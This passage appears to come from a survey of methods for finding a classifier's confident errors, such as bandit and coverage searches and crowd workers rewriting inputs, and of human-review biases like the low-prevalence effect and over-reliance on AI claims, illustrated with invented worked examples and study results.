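The stratified sample doesn't have this problem, even though its yield isn't the error rate either. Suppose that a filter is confident about 98% of pages and wrong on 0.1% of these, and that it is unsure about the other 2% and wrong on 18% of them. A sample with equal numbers from both groups would have a yield of about 9%. But the firm knows how large each group is, so it can weight the results accordingly:

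error rate = 0.98 × 0.1% + 0.02 × 18% = 0.46%

These numbers are invented, but they show how a stratified sample can have a yield of 9% when the actual error rate is less than half a percent. They may also explain why the two accounts of Beat the Machine differ. Attenberg and colleagues report yields roughly 1.5 to 3 times the stratified sample's, while Ipeirotis puts the error rate among the workers' pages at 10 to 100 times the "base error rate". In the example, a yield of 27% would be three times the sample's yield but almost 60 times the actual error rate.

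The gap was even larger in Redwood's case. Before retraining, about three in 100,000 of the continuations that the classifier let through contained an injury. Someone reading them at random, at ten seconds each, would need about 93 hours to find one, while the contractors needed 20 minutes without the tool.

A search for errors can rank the worse of two classifiers higher. Suppose one filter misses every hateful page in a single uncommon language, and another misses more hateful pages overall but with no obvious pattern. Workers could find many errors in the first filter once someone tried that language, but they might struggle to find errors in the second. The second filter would then look better in the search, even though it performs worse in ordinary use.

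The results of a search for failures are more directly relevant if other people are also looking for them. The owner of a hateful website who wants advertising income has a reason to reword its pages until the filter passes them. Attenberg and colleagues compare their workers to the hackers firms hire to break into their own systems. Against a determined opponent, the time it takes to find a failure may matter more than the error rate on random pages, and increasing that time from 20 minutes to 44 would provide little protection.

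After workers find a type of error, a firm can estimate how common it is in ordinary use. Ipeirotis planned to do this by looking for web pages similar to the newly found errors, and to pay workers more for errors that turned out to be common. Suppose workers discover that the hate-speech filter fails in one language, which accounts for one million of the billion pages the filter processes. The firm draws 1,000 of those million pages at random, and reviewers find ten hateful pages that the filter passed. This suggests that the filter missed about 10,000 hateful pages in the language, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5,000 to 18,000.

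If the filter misses 50,000 hateful pages in total, as in the earlier example, this one gap would account for about a fifth of them. Reviewers would have to read about 200,000 random pages from the whole web to find ten missed hateful pages of any kind. The count covers only the gap the workers found, so it is a rough minimum for the number of missed pages and doesn't include those in gaps nobody thought to look for.

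## Spreading a review budget across different kinds of input

In Beat the Machine, workers chose where to look for a classifier's errors. An algorithm can make that choice instead, so that reviewers only judge the labels it shows them. Lakkaraju and colleagues developed what they believe was the first such algorithm for finding errors a classifier makes with high confidence. It uses only the classifier's labels and confidence, so a firm can apply it to a classifier bought from another company without knowing how that company trained it.

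The algorithm assumes that confident errors form clusters, like the white dogs that a classifier labels "cat". But a reviewer who finds one such dog and then checks only white dogs will never discover that the classifier mislabels brown dogs too. The algorithm therefore has to divide a limited number of checks between kinds of input that have already yielded errors and kinds that reviewers have rarely checked.

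### Sorting the inputs into groups

The firm first picks the label that harms it most when wrongly assigned, which for the hate-speech filter is "harmless". The algorithm takes all inputs that received this label with confidence above some threshold and sorts them into groups. Each group has a description, such as "contains 'club' but not 'music'". A standard data-mining method proposes many descriptions, and the algorithm picks from them until every input belongs to a group. It favours short descriptions, and groups whose members have similar features and confidence but differ from the members of other groups.

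Spreading a review budget across groups of inputs helps only if some groups contain many more errors than others. Lakkaraju and colleagues measured this with entropy, which is lower when a few groups contain most of the errors. Entropy was about 32–37% lower for their groups than when they shuffled the same inputs randomly among groups of the same sizes.

### Choosing the next group

Choosing which group to check is a multi-armed bandit problem, named after slot machines ("one-armed bandits"). A gambler has a limited number of coins and a row of machines that pay out at different, unknown rates. If the gambler puts a coin in the machine that has paid best so far, that coin can't be used to test whether another machine pays better. Each group is a machine, or "arm", each check is a coin, and each error found is a payout.

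A common solution gives every group a score and checks a random input from the group with the highest one:

score = (errors found in group / checks in group) + √(2 × ln(all checks so far) / checks in group)

The first part is the group's yield so far. The second is a bonus for uncertainty, which shrinks as reviewers check the group and slowly grows while they check others.

Lakkaraju and colleagues adapted this approach because groups run out of inputs to check. Their version gives old results less weight as a group shrinks, so a result from when 40 inputs were left counts half as much once only 20 are left. They also subtract a penalty for the reviewer's time, which is larger for long texts. Neither change matters in the following invented example, where the groups are large and every check takes the same time.

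Suppose the hate-speech filter has labelled 3,000 pages harmless, each with confidence 0.9. They form three groups of 1,000:

- copies of a single text, with small differences
- forum pages on ten topics, with 100 pages on each
- news pages on ten topics, with 100 pages on each

The copied text is hateful, so every label in that group is wrong. Every third forum page reviewed is hateful, starting with the second, and the news pages are harmless. The reviewer makes no mistakes. The algorithm checks each group once, then uses the scores to choose which group to check next.

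| Check | Score: copies | Score: forums | Score: news | Group checked | Filter's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | – | – | Copies | Wrong |
| 2 | – | – | – | Forums | Right |
| 3 | – | – | – | News | Right |
| 4 | 2.48 | 1.48 | 1.48 | Copies | Wrong |
| 5 | 2.18 | 1.67 | 1.67 | Copies | Wrong |
| 6 | 2.04 | 1.79 | 1.79 | Copies | Wrong |
| 7 | 1.95 | 1.89 | 1.89 | Copies | Wrong |
| 8 | 1.88 | 1.97 | 1.97 | Forums | Wrong |
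| 9 | 1.91 | 1.94 | 2.04 | News | Right |
| 10 | 1.94 | 1.98 | 1.48 | Forums | Right |

The reviewer finds six errors in ten checks, but five of those errors are the same text. The bonus brings the algorithm back to the forums at check 8, even though the first forum page had the right label.

### How the bandit search performed

Lakkaraju and colleagues tested their method on four collections: two sets of 10,000 sentences from film websites, 50,000 Amazon reviews, and 25,000 photographs of cats and dogs. They caused the confident errors on purpose by removing some kinds of sentence from the training data, training on reviews of electronics but testing on reviews of books, and training the photograph classifier only on black dogs and on cats that weren't black. They used gold labels in place of a reviewer and set the budget at 20% of the confidently labelled inputs.

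The experiments measured regret, the gap between a search's total reward and what it would earn by always choosing the group with the highest expected reward. On all four collections, the full method had lower regret than random selection, the low-confidence rule and two versions of the distance rule. Among the photographs, it checked few white cats, which the classifier had seen in training. It kept checking brown dogs, and it checked white chihuahuas until none were left.

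### A reward for representing more inputs

Bansal and Weld (2018), in *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns*, object that this search earns as much for another copy of a known error as for the first error of a new kind. It also earns the same for an error on a very unusual page as for one on a page that thousands of others resemble. They propose a different reward:

reward = sum over all pages of (confidence in the page's label × page's similarity to the closest error found)

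The sum includes pages that nobody has checked. Similarity ranges from 0 to 1, and each page counts only towards its closest error, so two errors can't both receive the full reward for the same page.

In the example, suppose two pages have a similarity of 0.9 if they are copies of the same text or share a group and topic, and 0 otherwise. The first error found among the copies scores about 1,000 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 810. A second copy raises only its own similarity, from 0.9 to 1, so it scores 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The first error found on a forum topic scores about 100 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 81.

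A reward with diminishing returns of this kind is called submodular. Adding an error to a set of known errors never increases the reward more than adding it to a subset of those errors would. This is because a new error increases the reward for a page only if it is more similar to the page than the closest known error is. As the set grows, the closest error's similarity to the page can rise but not fall, so the possible gain from a new error shrinks or stays the same.

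If an algorithm knew where all the errors were, it could pick the most rewarding error at each step and be sure of reaching at least a fixed fraction of the best possible reward. A real search doesn't know this. Bansal and Weld's algorithm therefore multiplies the possible gain by an estimated probability that the label is wrong. The estimate starts at 1 minus the confidence and changes with the results from the group. If the starting estimate has the weight of one check, then in the example

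probability of error = (0.1 + errors found in group) / (1 + checks in group)

At first, the expected gain is 0.1 × 810 = 81 for a copy and 0.1 × 81 = 8.1 for a forum or news page, so the algorithm checks a copy. Checking a second copy would add almost nothing, even if its label is probably wrong, so the algorithm next checks a forum page and a news page. It finds no error in either and returns to the forums, where it finds one. That error raises the expected gain from other forum topics to about 30, so the algorithm uses its remaining checks on them.

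| After ten checks | Bandit search | Coverage search |
|---|---|---|
| Checks of copies, forums and news | 5, 3 and 2 | 1, 8 and 1 |
| Errors found | 6 | 4 |
| Different texts or topics with an error | 2 | 4 |
| Coverage reward | 891 | 1,053 |

The bandit search is better for a firm that only wants to find as many wrong labels as possible, while the coverage search is better for learning where the filter fails. Once the firm knows about the copied text, it can find the other copies with an ordinary text search.

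Bansal and Weld tested their algorithm on the same four collections, which they had to recreate because Lakkaraju and colleagues hadn't released their data. The last column compares their algorithm with a search that was given the location of every error.

| Collection | Coverage reward compared with bandit search | Share of the all-knowing search's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences, subjective or objective | +24% | 63% |
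| Sentences, positive or negative | +43% | 59% |
| Amazon reviews | +42% | 74% |
| Cats and dogs | +46% | 48% |

These gains are unsurprising because, as Bansal and Weld acknowledge, the bandit search optimizes for a different reward. The photographs show the difference more directly, since most of the first five errors from a bandit search showed similar tabby cats near a cage, while the coverage search found a more varied set.

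### Comparing errors with what confidence predicts

Lakkaraju and colleagues counted any error with a confidence above 0.65 as a confident error, but even a well-calibrated classifier makes many of these. In *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence*, Karsten Maurer and Walter Bennette therefore divide the number of errors found by the number that the classifier's confidence predicts:

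discovery ratio = errors found / sum of (1 − confidence) over all checked labels

If reviewers find 30 errors among 100 labels with confidence 0.7, the ratio of observed to expected errors is 1. If they find 15 errors among 100 labels with confidence 0.95, where only 5 are expected, the ratio is 3, so the classifier is badly overconfident there.

Maurer and Bennette also repeated Bansal and Weld's comparison, using 1,000 random samples from each collection and 100 checks per sample. The low-confidence rule received a higher coverage reward than the coverage search on all four collections, the opposite of Bansal and Weld's result. Maurer and Bennette explain that the coverage reward depends on the classifier's confidence in the pages an error represents, not in the error itself. A search can therefore get a high reward by finding many easy errors just above the threshold. The advantage Bansal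 and Weld reported for the coverage search may depend on details of their experiment.

Maurer and Bennette's own search gives a larger reward for errors the classifier made with higher confidence, and it also encourages variety. On the two sets of sentences, its discovery ratio was similar to those of the other searches. On the photographs, its median ratio was 1.2 times that of the coverage search and 1.6 times that of either the bandit search or the low-confidence rule.

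The discovery ratio doesn't measure variety. In the invented example, ten labels with confidence 0.9 should include one error, so the bandit search scores 6 and the coverage search scores 4, although five of the bandit's six errors are the same text. The ratio is also unstable at very high confidence. One error among 100 labels with confidence 0.999 gives a ratio of 10, and a second error would double it.

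### Asking workers to contradict a rule

These searches can find errors only in a collection the firm already has. *Contradict the Machine* (Vandenhof and Law, 2019) also uses people's ability to think of new inputs. Its algorithm approximates the classifier's confident decisions with short rules, such as "a film review that contains 'best' but not 'bad' is positive". A crowd worker sees a rule and a matching review that the classifier has confidently labelled positive. If the review is negative, the worker reports the error. Otherwise, the worker tries to rewrite it as a negative review that still fits the rule, such as "Even the best actors couldn't save this dull film". A bandit algorithm chooses which rule to show next.

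Vandenhof and Law tested this on Amazon Mechanical Turk with film reviews, food reviews and text messages, some of them spam. After subtracting the cost of each answer, the total reward was 67.5%, 32.1% and 68.5% higher, respectively, than with Lakkaraju and colleagues' bandit search. Part of the gain came from errors in texts the workers had rewritten, which the bandit search could not have found. The size of the gain also depends on the cost assigned to rewriting a text relative to judging one. Like the texts that contractors wrote for Redwood Research, the rewritten texts don't show how often the classifier fails in ordinary use.

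The rules seem to have mattered more than the bandit, because choosing rules at random worked about as well as using the bandit to choose them. Without any rules, the results were much worse for food reviews and text messages but not for film reviews. Vandenhof and Law point out that the film-review rules approximated the classifier poorly, with a precision of only 60.7%. An inaccurate description of what a classifier does may therefore help workers no more than having none.

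### Finding errors in photographs

Text can be grouped by the words it contains, but pixels are a poor guide to what a photograph shows. In *Iterative Human-in-the-Loop Discovery of Unknown Unknowns in Image Datasets* (2021), Han, Dong and Demartini used captions written by people instead. They trained a classifier on zebras, birds and trains, then tested it on photographs that also included airplanes, giraffes and clocks. For each photograph the classifier labelled confidently, they listed the 100 most similar photographs twice, once by the classifier's features and once by the nouns in the captions. If the two lists differed a lot, they treated the label as suspicious. For example, a photograph of an airplane might be most similar to birds by the classifier's features but to other airplanes by its caption.

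For the same number of selected photographs, this method found more confident errors than the bandit or the coverage search. But when Han and colleagues retrained the classifier on the selected photographs, those from the coverage search improved it more, up to about 500 photographs, because they represented the three missing categories more evenly.

The comparison also leaves out much of the human work. The caption method needs captions for all 1,000 test photographs before it selects 100 of them, while the other searches need one answer for each photograph they select. Han and colleagues could use a public collection that already had five captions per photograph, but a firm would usually have to pay for captions.

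In *What Should You Know?*, Sharifi Noorian, Qiu and colleagues (2022) asked crowd workers to explain a classifier's errors on photographs of rooms. In one task, workers named the objects that identify the room, and in another they described the parts of the image that the classifier had relied on. In one case, the classifier labelled a kitchen a conference room because it relied on a chair and the ceiling and ignored the oven and sink. The method then flags other confidently labelled images from the same group as likely errors.

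Sharifi Noorian and colleagues compared the methods by F1 score, which combines the share of flagged images that are errors with the share of all errors that the method flags. Their method scored on average 31% higher than the bandit search, with gains ranging from 3% to 64% across eight comparisons. In one comparison the bandit search flagged a larger share of the errors (63% against 53%), although they claim the best result on every measure. They caused many of the errors by removing particular objects from the training data, such as ovens from kitchens. People can easily name a missing oven, so the method may work less well when the cause of an error is hard to describe.

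### From a known error to a new hypothesis

A person who has seen one error can also suggest where to look next. In *Illuminating Blind Spots of Language Models with Targeted Agent-in-the-Loop Synthetic Data*, Lippmann, Spaan and Yang (2025) gave people or GPT-3.5 Turbo examples of confident errors by two other language models. They asked for a hypothesis about the cause, such as difficulty with uncommon words, and then for a different weakness the classifier might have. The people or GPT-3.5 Turbo also wrote new examples to fit each hypothesis, which the researchers added to the training data.

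Many of the errors came from small automatic changes to the text, such as replacing a word with a synonym. Retraining on examples written by GPT-3.5 Turbo reduced confident errors by 23% on average, and retraining on human-written examples reduced them by 22%. Adding known errors with the correct labels to the training data reduced them by 7–9%, depending on the classifier. This is some evidence that the hypotheses covered errors beyond those already found, though Lippmann and colleagues didn't measure how many different weaknesses they had uncovered.

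The results behind these averages differed greatly between tasks. Human-written examples did better in all four comparisons on judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. The model's examples did better in all four on judging whether a sentence answers a question, a task that several participants hadn't fully understood. One set of human-written examples for that task increased the number of errors by 5%. The human work cost $1,072, compared with $46 for the model's. All the models were already old in 2025, so newer ones could change the results and the costs.

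### Errors that the groups don't separate

A search can learn from past errors only if the features distinguish inputs with errors from those without. Lakkaraju and colleagues acknowledge that otherwise no algorithm would do better than searching blindly. For example, if a hateful community uses the word "skittles" as a code for refugees, features based on single words group its pages with harmless pages about sweets. If the filter's errors are spread evenly over all the groups of pages, the bandit search gains nothing by preferring one.

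The experiments may make this problem look smaller than it is. When Bansal and Weld recreated the two sets of sentences, they removed training sentences that a decision tree had grouped together by shared features. The resulting errors were therefore likely to share features too, so a search that sorts sentences by their words had a good chance of finding them. Training on electronics and testing on books is closer to what happens in practice, because nobody chose in advance which sentences would cause errors.

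A poor similarity measure can also make a coverage reward misleading. Bansal and Weld compared photographs by their pixels, so a known error could seem to represent photographs with similar colours but different content. Similarly, in the student experiments with newsgroup messages, a wrong label was weak evidence about loosely similar messages.

Errors must also be common enough to guide the search. If one page in 20,000 is a hateful page that the classifier missed, checking a few hundred pages will almost always find none. The algorithm then can't distinguish a group with a few serious errors from one with no errors.

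### When reviewers answer wrongly

All these searches treat the reviewer's answer as correct, so a reviewer's mistakes also affect later checks. Suppose 40% of the labels in one group are wrong because of coded insults, and reviewers recognise 25% of these errors. In another group, 15% are wrong because of plain insults, and reviewers recognise 90% of them. Reviewers will report errors on 10% of the pages they check in the first group and 13.5% in the second. The bandit search will therefore tend to direct reviewers to the second group and away from the errors they find hardest to recognise, even though the first group's error rate is more than twice as high.

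False alarms are a bigger problem for the coverage search. If a reviewer wrongly rejects the label on a harmless news page, the algorithm credits the error to all 100 pages on that topic, which leaves little expected gain from checking another of them. A false acceptance does less damage in the example. If the reviewer approves the first copy of the hateful text, the expected gain from checking another copy falls from 81 to about 41, but that is still five times the gain from a forum or news page, so the algorithm checks another copy next.

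Lakkaraju and colleagues suggested collecting several answers for the same input but didn't test this. *Sequential Causal Discovery with Noisy Language Model Priors* (2025) describes a similar problem in which a language model supplies the answers. Its method treats each possible question as an arm of a bandit and asks the same question several times because the model's answers vary.

A firm that can't afford to repeat every check could ask for a second opinion on the first few answers in each group, since these most influence where the search goes next. But this won't help with coded insults that most reviewers would approve, so the search will still move away from a group that contains them.

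## When the thing to be found is rare

Most examples so far assume reviewers have a fixed chance of recognising an error, such as three in four. In practice, that chance can fall when errors become rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect and have found it in many experiments where people search for a target. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that in an early experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7% of targets when half the trials contained one and 30% when only 1% did.

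### Why people say "no" more often

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that when targets were rare, people demanded far more evidence before saying "yes", but their ability to tell targets from other things didn't reliably change. The demand for more evidence therefore explains the extra misses much better than a loss of ability does. The size of the shift is less certain, because smaller studies reported larger shifts, which may be a sign of publication bias, and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons came with enough data to include.

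Demanding more evidence is reasonable for someone who wants to make as few mistakes as possible. Suppose a person judges 1,000 blood cells, of which 100 are abnormal. Their impressions of how abnormal the cells look follow two bell curves, one for normal cells and one for abnormal cells, with averages two standard deviations apart. The table compares a person who demands as much evidence as they would if half the cells were abnormal with one who makes the fewest mistakes.

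| | Evidence suited to 50% abnormal | Fewest mistakes at 10% abnormal |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal cells missed, out of 100 | 16 | 54 |
| False alarms, out of 900 | 143 | 16 |
| Total mistakes | 159 | 70 |

The second person makes fewer than half as many mistakes but misses most of the abnormal cells. Those results are worse if a miss does much more harm than a false alarm, as it does in cancer screening and for advertisers trying to keep their ads off hateful pages.

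### Students who missed half of the abnormal cells

In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when several people label the same rare cases. They began with existing data from 96 students who had judged whether photographed white blood cells were blasts, abnormal cells that are often a sign of leukaemia. Three specialists had supplied the gold labels. The students practised with feedback and then worked without it, but before each block of images the researchers told them what share were blasts. For 39 students the share was 25%, 50% or 75%. The other 57 saw some blocks with 50% blasts and the rest with either 10% or 90%.

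When blasts were rarer, the students missed a larger share of them and wrongly called fewer normal cells blasts. In the blocks where 10% of the cells were blasts, they missed 51.1% of the blasts on average.

Epping and colleagues then simulated groups by drawing up to seven students' answers to the same image and taking the majority. Larger groups usually missed fewer blasts and raised fewer false alarms. But in the blocks with 10% blasts, larger groups missed more blasts, as expected from a majority vote when individuals miss more than half of them. Likewise, larger groups raised more false alarms in the blocks with 90% blasts.

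Because the miss rate is so close to half, a majority vote should raise it only slightly. If every student missed every blast with probability 0.511, a majority vote of seven would miss 52% of them. In practice, a firm could pay for seven answers per image and find no more blasts than with one.

### A contest with two mixes of feedback

For their own experiment, Epping and colleagues used DiagnosUs, an app where people compete to label medical images. Two of the researchers work for Centaur Labs, the company that makes the app. The 290 participants each judged at least 200 images. A third of the images had known answers, which participants saw right after responding, and their performance on these determined who won prizes of $1 to $30. Participants got no feedback on the other two thirds, which stood in for the images a customer would want labelled.

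Blasts made up 20% of these unlabelled images for everyone. The researchers randomly divided the app's users into four groups. Among the images that came with feedback, blasts made up 20% for two groups and 50% for the other two. In each pair, one group answered yes or no and the other used a slider to give the probability that the cell was a blast.

With the balanced feedback, both individual participants and groups of nine missed fewer blasts and raised more false alarms on the unlabelled images, so their mistakes were split much more evenly between the two kinds. This helps if misses are worse than false alarms, but it doesn't show that people became better at recognising blasts. Participants with balanced feedback also saw more blasts overall (about 30% of all images instead of 20%), so the experiment can't separate the effect of the feedback from the effect of seeing more blasts.

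The table shows the approximate miss rates of those whose feedback images contained only 20% blasts.

| Type of answer | One person | Group of nine |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 35–40% | 28% |
| Probability | 35–40% | well below 28% |
| Probability, recalibrated for each person | 58% | 55% |
| Probability, recalibrated for each person and then for the group | – | 9% |

Asking for probabilities made little difference to individuals but helped groups, because an average reflects how sure people are. For example, if five people put the probability of a blast at 40% and four put it at 90%, the majority would call the cell normal, but the average probability is 62%.

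### Recalibrating people and groups

Recalibration corrects people who regularly give probabilities that are too low or too high. Epping and colleagues fitted a curve to the images with known answers and then applied it to the unlabelled ones. If p is the original probability and f the corrected one, then

ln(f / (1 − f)) = α × ln(p / (1 − p)) + β

The number β moves all the probabilities up or down, and α pushes them towards the extremes or towards the middle.

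They first fitted a separate curve for each person, which raised the miss rate to 58%. A correction can have this effect because a person with only weak evidence should rarely put the probability of a rare event above 50%. Suppose a cell's appearance is three times as likely for a blast as for a normal cell. If 20% of cells are blasts, the odds that the cell is a blast are 1 to 4 before looking and 3 to 4 afterwards, so the correct probability is 43%.

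Averaging can't solve this. If nine people each have independent evidence of this strength, a blast is almost certain, but their average answer is still 43%. Real labellers look at the same photograph, so their evidence overlaps, but their agreement is still stronger evidence than one person's opinion. About three quarters of the images with a group average between 29% and 43% were blasts.

Epping and colleagues therefore fitted a second curve to the group averages. With the invented values α = 2 and β = 2.3, a group average of 0.36 becomes 0.76, so a cell the group would have called normal now counts as a blast. An average of 0.10 only rises to 0.11. In the experiment, this correction reduced misses to about 9% and left false alarms at about 3%. A group would miss about 14 of the 150 blasts, compared with 42 under a majority vote, and wrongly flag about 18 of the 600 normal images.

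For a yes-or-no decision, this correction has the same effect as lowering the cutoff. In the invented example, a cell counts as a blast if its average is above 0.24. A firm with only yes-or-no votes could flag a cell when at least three of nine people call it a blast. Epping and colleagues compared their method with a simple majority, so a lower vote threshold might achieve some of the improvement without probabilities.

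Recalibration also restored the benefit of larger groups. With individual correction alone, the miss rate stayed near 55% no matter how many answers the researchers combined, but with the group correction it fell steadily as they added more.

The image classifiers that the team trained on these labels had largely the same faults as the labels. Classifiers trained on the majority votes in the table missed 24% of blasts, while the votes themselves missed 28%.

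### When the effect disappears or reverses

The effect seems to depend on people finding out that targets are rare. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, used similar images but didn't tell participants how common blasts were. With feedback after each image, both novices and medical professionals became more reluctant to say "blast" when the share of blasts fell from 50% to 20%, though the professionals changed less. Without feedback, neither group changed much. Caruso and colleagues likewise found across studies that the shift was larger with feedback after every trial.

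The reluctance can also persist. Twelve of the novices had the feedback session first, and in the next session, without feedback, they were still reluctant to say "blast" even when half of the cells were blasts.

*Hip fracture or not?* (Zhang, Hung and colleagues, 2023), a study of hip X-rays, found signs of the opposite effect. Medical staff read one set of images in which 80% showed fractures and another in which 20% did, without feedback. Specialists missed 20% of fractures in the first set and 24% in the second, while non-specialists missed 28% and 25%. The change in willingness to report a fracture differed significantly between the two groups, but neither group's change was statistically significant on its own. The second set contained only ten fractures. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier study of radiologists, by Gur and colleagues, that found at most a marginal effect.

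### What happens when a classifier improves

These results suggest that as a classifier improves and its reviewers see fewer errors, they may miss a larger share of those that remain. The number they miss can still fall. Suppose Wolfe and colleagues' figures applied to a queue of 1,000 labels. If 500 labels were wrong, reviewers would miss 7% of them, or 35. If only 10 were wrong, they would miss 30%, or 3. The firm would be wrong to assume that reviewers still catch 93% of errors in the second case.

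The order of the queue could matter for the same reason. A reviewer who starts with the lowest-confidence labels sees many errors at first and then fewer. If they become more reluctant to reject a label as they go, they will be most reluctant when they reach the high-confidence errors.

However, the people in these experiments judged cells or X-rays, not a classifier's answers. A classifier's label gives reviewers something to agree with, which could make the effect stronger. But many reviewers never learn whether their verdicts were right, and the effect may be weak without feedback or a known error rate.

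People can also miss rare things because they never look at them. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most misses of rare targets to lapses of attention. Reviewers are more likely to overlook something in a long web page than in a photograph of a single cell, and recalibration won't help them find an insult they never read.

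Few studies test this directly, and the closest with human reviewers may be *Hacking The Human* (Sawyer and Hancock, 2018). Participants each handled 300 emails in a simulated office job, and attacks made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the messages. An attack was significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate. Sawyer and Hancock call this a "prevalence paradox", because a filter that stops most attacks makes people worse at noticing the rest. But Kaspersky, a security company, notes that there were only 33 participants, all students. If the three groups were equal in size, the 1% result is based on about 33 attacks in total.

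*Counting the Bandages* (2026) reports an experiment that varied the error rate in AI-written drafts, but the reviewer was also an AI model, Claude Sonnet 5.5. According to its instructions, checking one line of a financial statement took 3 minutes and a missed error would waste 10 hours. A full check took 27 minutes, so it was worthwhile only if the error rate exceeded 27/600, or 4.5%. The model checked more when the stated error rate was higher. A person who knows that a classifier is rarely wrong has the same reason to check less, and would then miss more errors even if they judged each item they checked as carefully as before.

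### Planting known errors in the queue

A firm can make errors more common for its reviewers by planting some. Airports do something similar when they project images of weapons into the X-rays of passengers' bags, mainly to train and monitor staff. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this also helps people find real targets. Students looked for a T or an O among similar letters. The T and the O each appeared in 10% of 150 ordinary trials, and in one session the researchers mixed in 50 more trials that all contained a target.

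In the last of four experiments, the planted targets reduced misses on the ordinary trials from 31% to 26%, and false alarms stayed below 2%. Planting targets helped even without feedback on the planted trials, but then people got better at finding only the letter planted more often. In another experiment, all the planted targets were the same letter, and people got no better at finding the other one. If a firm plants only plain insults, its reviewers may therefore get no better at finding coded ones.

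Other attempts to reduce misses have had mixed results. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies in a later study, including slower responses and searching in pairs. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and these also raised false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image.

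Planting errors also takes up reviewers' time. In a queue of 1,000 labels with 10 errors, a firm would have to plant 980 more errors to bring their share to 50%. Even if this reduced the miss rate from 30% to 7%, reviewers would find only two or three more of the ten real errors. If they instead checked 980 new outputs with the original error rate and still missed 30%, they would find about seven more errors. Planting errors to find more real ones makes sense mainly when reviewers have no other outputs left to check.

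Planted errors are probably more useful for measuring how much reviewers miss. For companies whose AI agents do much of the work, *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes measuring the share of planted flaws that get past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. If reviewers catch 30 of 50 planted errors, their estimated miss rate is 40%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 26% to 55%.

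This estimate will be too low if the planted errors are easier to recognise than real ones, or if planting them makes reviewers more alert. Epping and colleagues recommend two sets of known items, one for feedback, with extra positive cases, and one for measurement, which matches the real prevalence. The second set has to be large when errors are rare. If 1% of the labels in a queue are already wrong, a firm that wants to plant 50 more errors without raising the error rate above 2% needs a queue of about 4,900 labels.

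## When reviewers see the machine's answer first

The students in Epping and colleagues' study judged blood cells without seeing a machine's answer, but people who review a classifier usually see its label before forming an opinion. Accepting a machine's wrong answer is a false acceptance, and it counts as over-reliance only if the reviewer's own check would have caught the error.

### Checking figures from company reports

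Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, studied how 2,784 crowd workers in the United States reviewed figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Each participant saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions. Each table came with a claim, for example that the company's indirect emissions in 2020 were 533 tonnes "according to the AI", which the participant marked as correct or incorrect.

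The researchers had written the claims, so they knew which were wrong and why. Some wrong claims gave the figure for another year or another type of emission. Others contained a wrong digit or broke the counting rules, which participants could read at the bottom of the screen.

The researchers randomly varied three things:

- whether the first three claims were all right or all wrong
- whether participants who rejected a claim also had to enter the correct value
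- whether the most accurate 10% would earn a bonus of £0.75 on top of the basic £1.95

The other seven claims, four wrong and three right, were the same for everyone, and only these counted towards the results. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had answered six questions about their attitude to AI and automation.

Beck and colleagues call every rejection of a claim a correction, even if the participant doesn't supply a new value. Undercorrection is the share of wrong claims that participants accept (false acceptances), and overcorrection is the share of right claims that they reject (false alarms).

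| | Corrections | Wrong claims accepted | Right claims rejected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Having to enter the correct value | Fewer | More | Fewer | 68%, compared with 66% |
| Three wrong claims at the start | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
| Bonus for accuracy | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
| More favourable attitude to AI | Fewer | More | Fewer | Lower |

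### Whether extra work hides errors

Beck and colleagues emphasise that people accepted more wrong claims when they had to enter the correct value to reject one. But these people were also slightly more accurate overall, by two percentage points. Each person reviewed seven claims, so this is a gain of 0.14 claims per person. The false alarms they avoided therefore outnumbered the additional errors they accepted by roughly one for every seven participants. When the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics, corrections and false alarms still fell significantly, but accuracy no longer differed. They describe the result as a "weak tendency" to save work by reporting fewer errors, which is more cautious than their abstract.

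The higher accuracy may not mean that people checked more carefully. The false-alarm rate depends on only three correct claims, apparently including one about BlackBerry that 79% of participants rejected. To see that it was correct, participants needed to know two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity. A participant who accepted this claim only to avoid typing would have counted as accurate.

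However, someone who has to enter the correct value must look for it in the table, and may then find that the AI's figure was right. This could reduce false alarms, but it doesn't explain why people would accept more wrong claims, whereas saving effort explains both changes.

A firm may still want to avoid the requirement if missed errors would do serious harm. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the claims and another correct those the first group rejects. Accepting a claim would then take the same work as rejecting it, though the firm should also expect more false alarms.

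### What attitude to AI predicts

Participants who viewed AI less favourably accepted fewer wrong claims and were more accurate, even after the researchers adjusted for sex, age, ethnicity and time spent on the task. The survey of attitudes came before the task, so the task can't have influenced their survey answers. But the researchers couldn't assign attitudes at random, so a trait that goes with scepticism, such as a habit of double-checking, might explain the difference.

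Beck and colleagues also say that attitude was the strongest predictor of performance, ahead of demographic traits. But they report no test that compares the two directly, and sex, age and ethnicity were significantly related to some of the results. The evidence supports the weaker claim that attitude predicts performance among people who are alike in these traits.

The accuracy advantage also depends on how many claims are wrong. More than half were wrong in the experiment, which favours people who reject many claims. The next table compares two invented reviewers.

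| | Sceptical reviewer | Favourable reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims rejected | 75% | 60% |
| Right claims rejected | 35% | 25% |
| Accuracy if four in seven claims are wrong | 71% | 66% |
| Accuracy if one in 20 claims is wrong | 66% | 74% |

The sceptic always finds a larger share of the errors, but is less accurate overall when errors are rare. A firm that wants to find errors would therefore prefer the sceptic, while one that scores its reviewers by accuracy could end up selecting people who accept almost everything.

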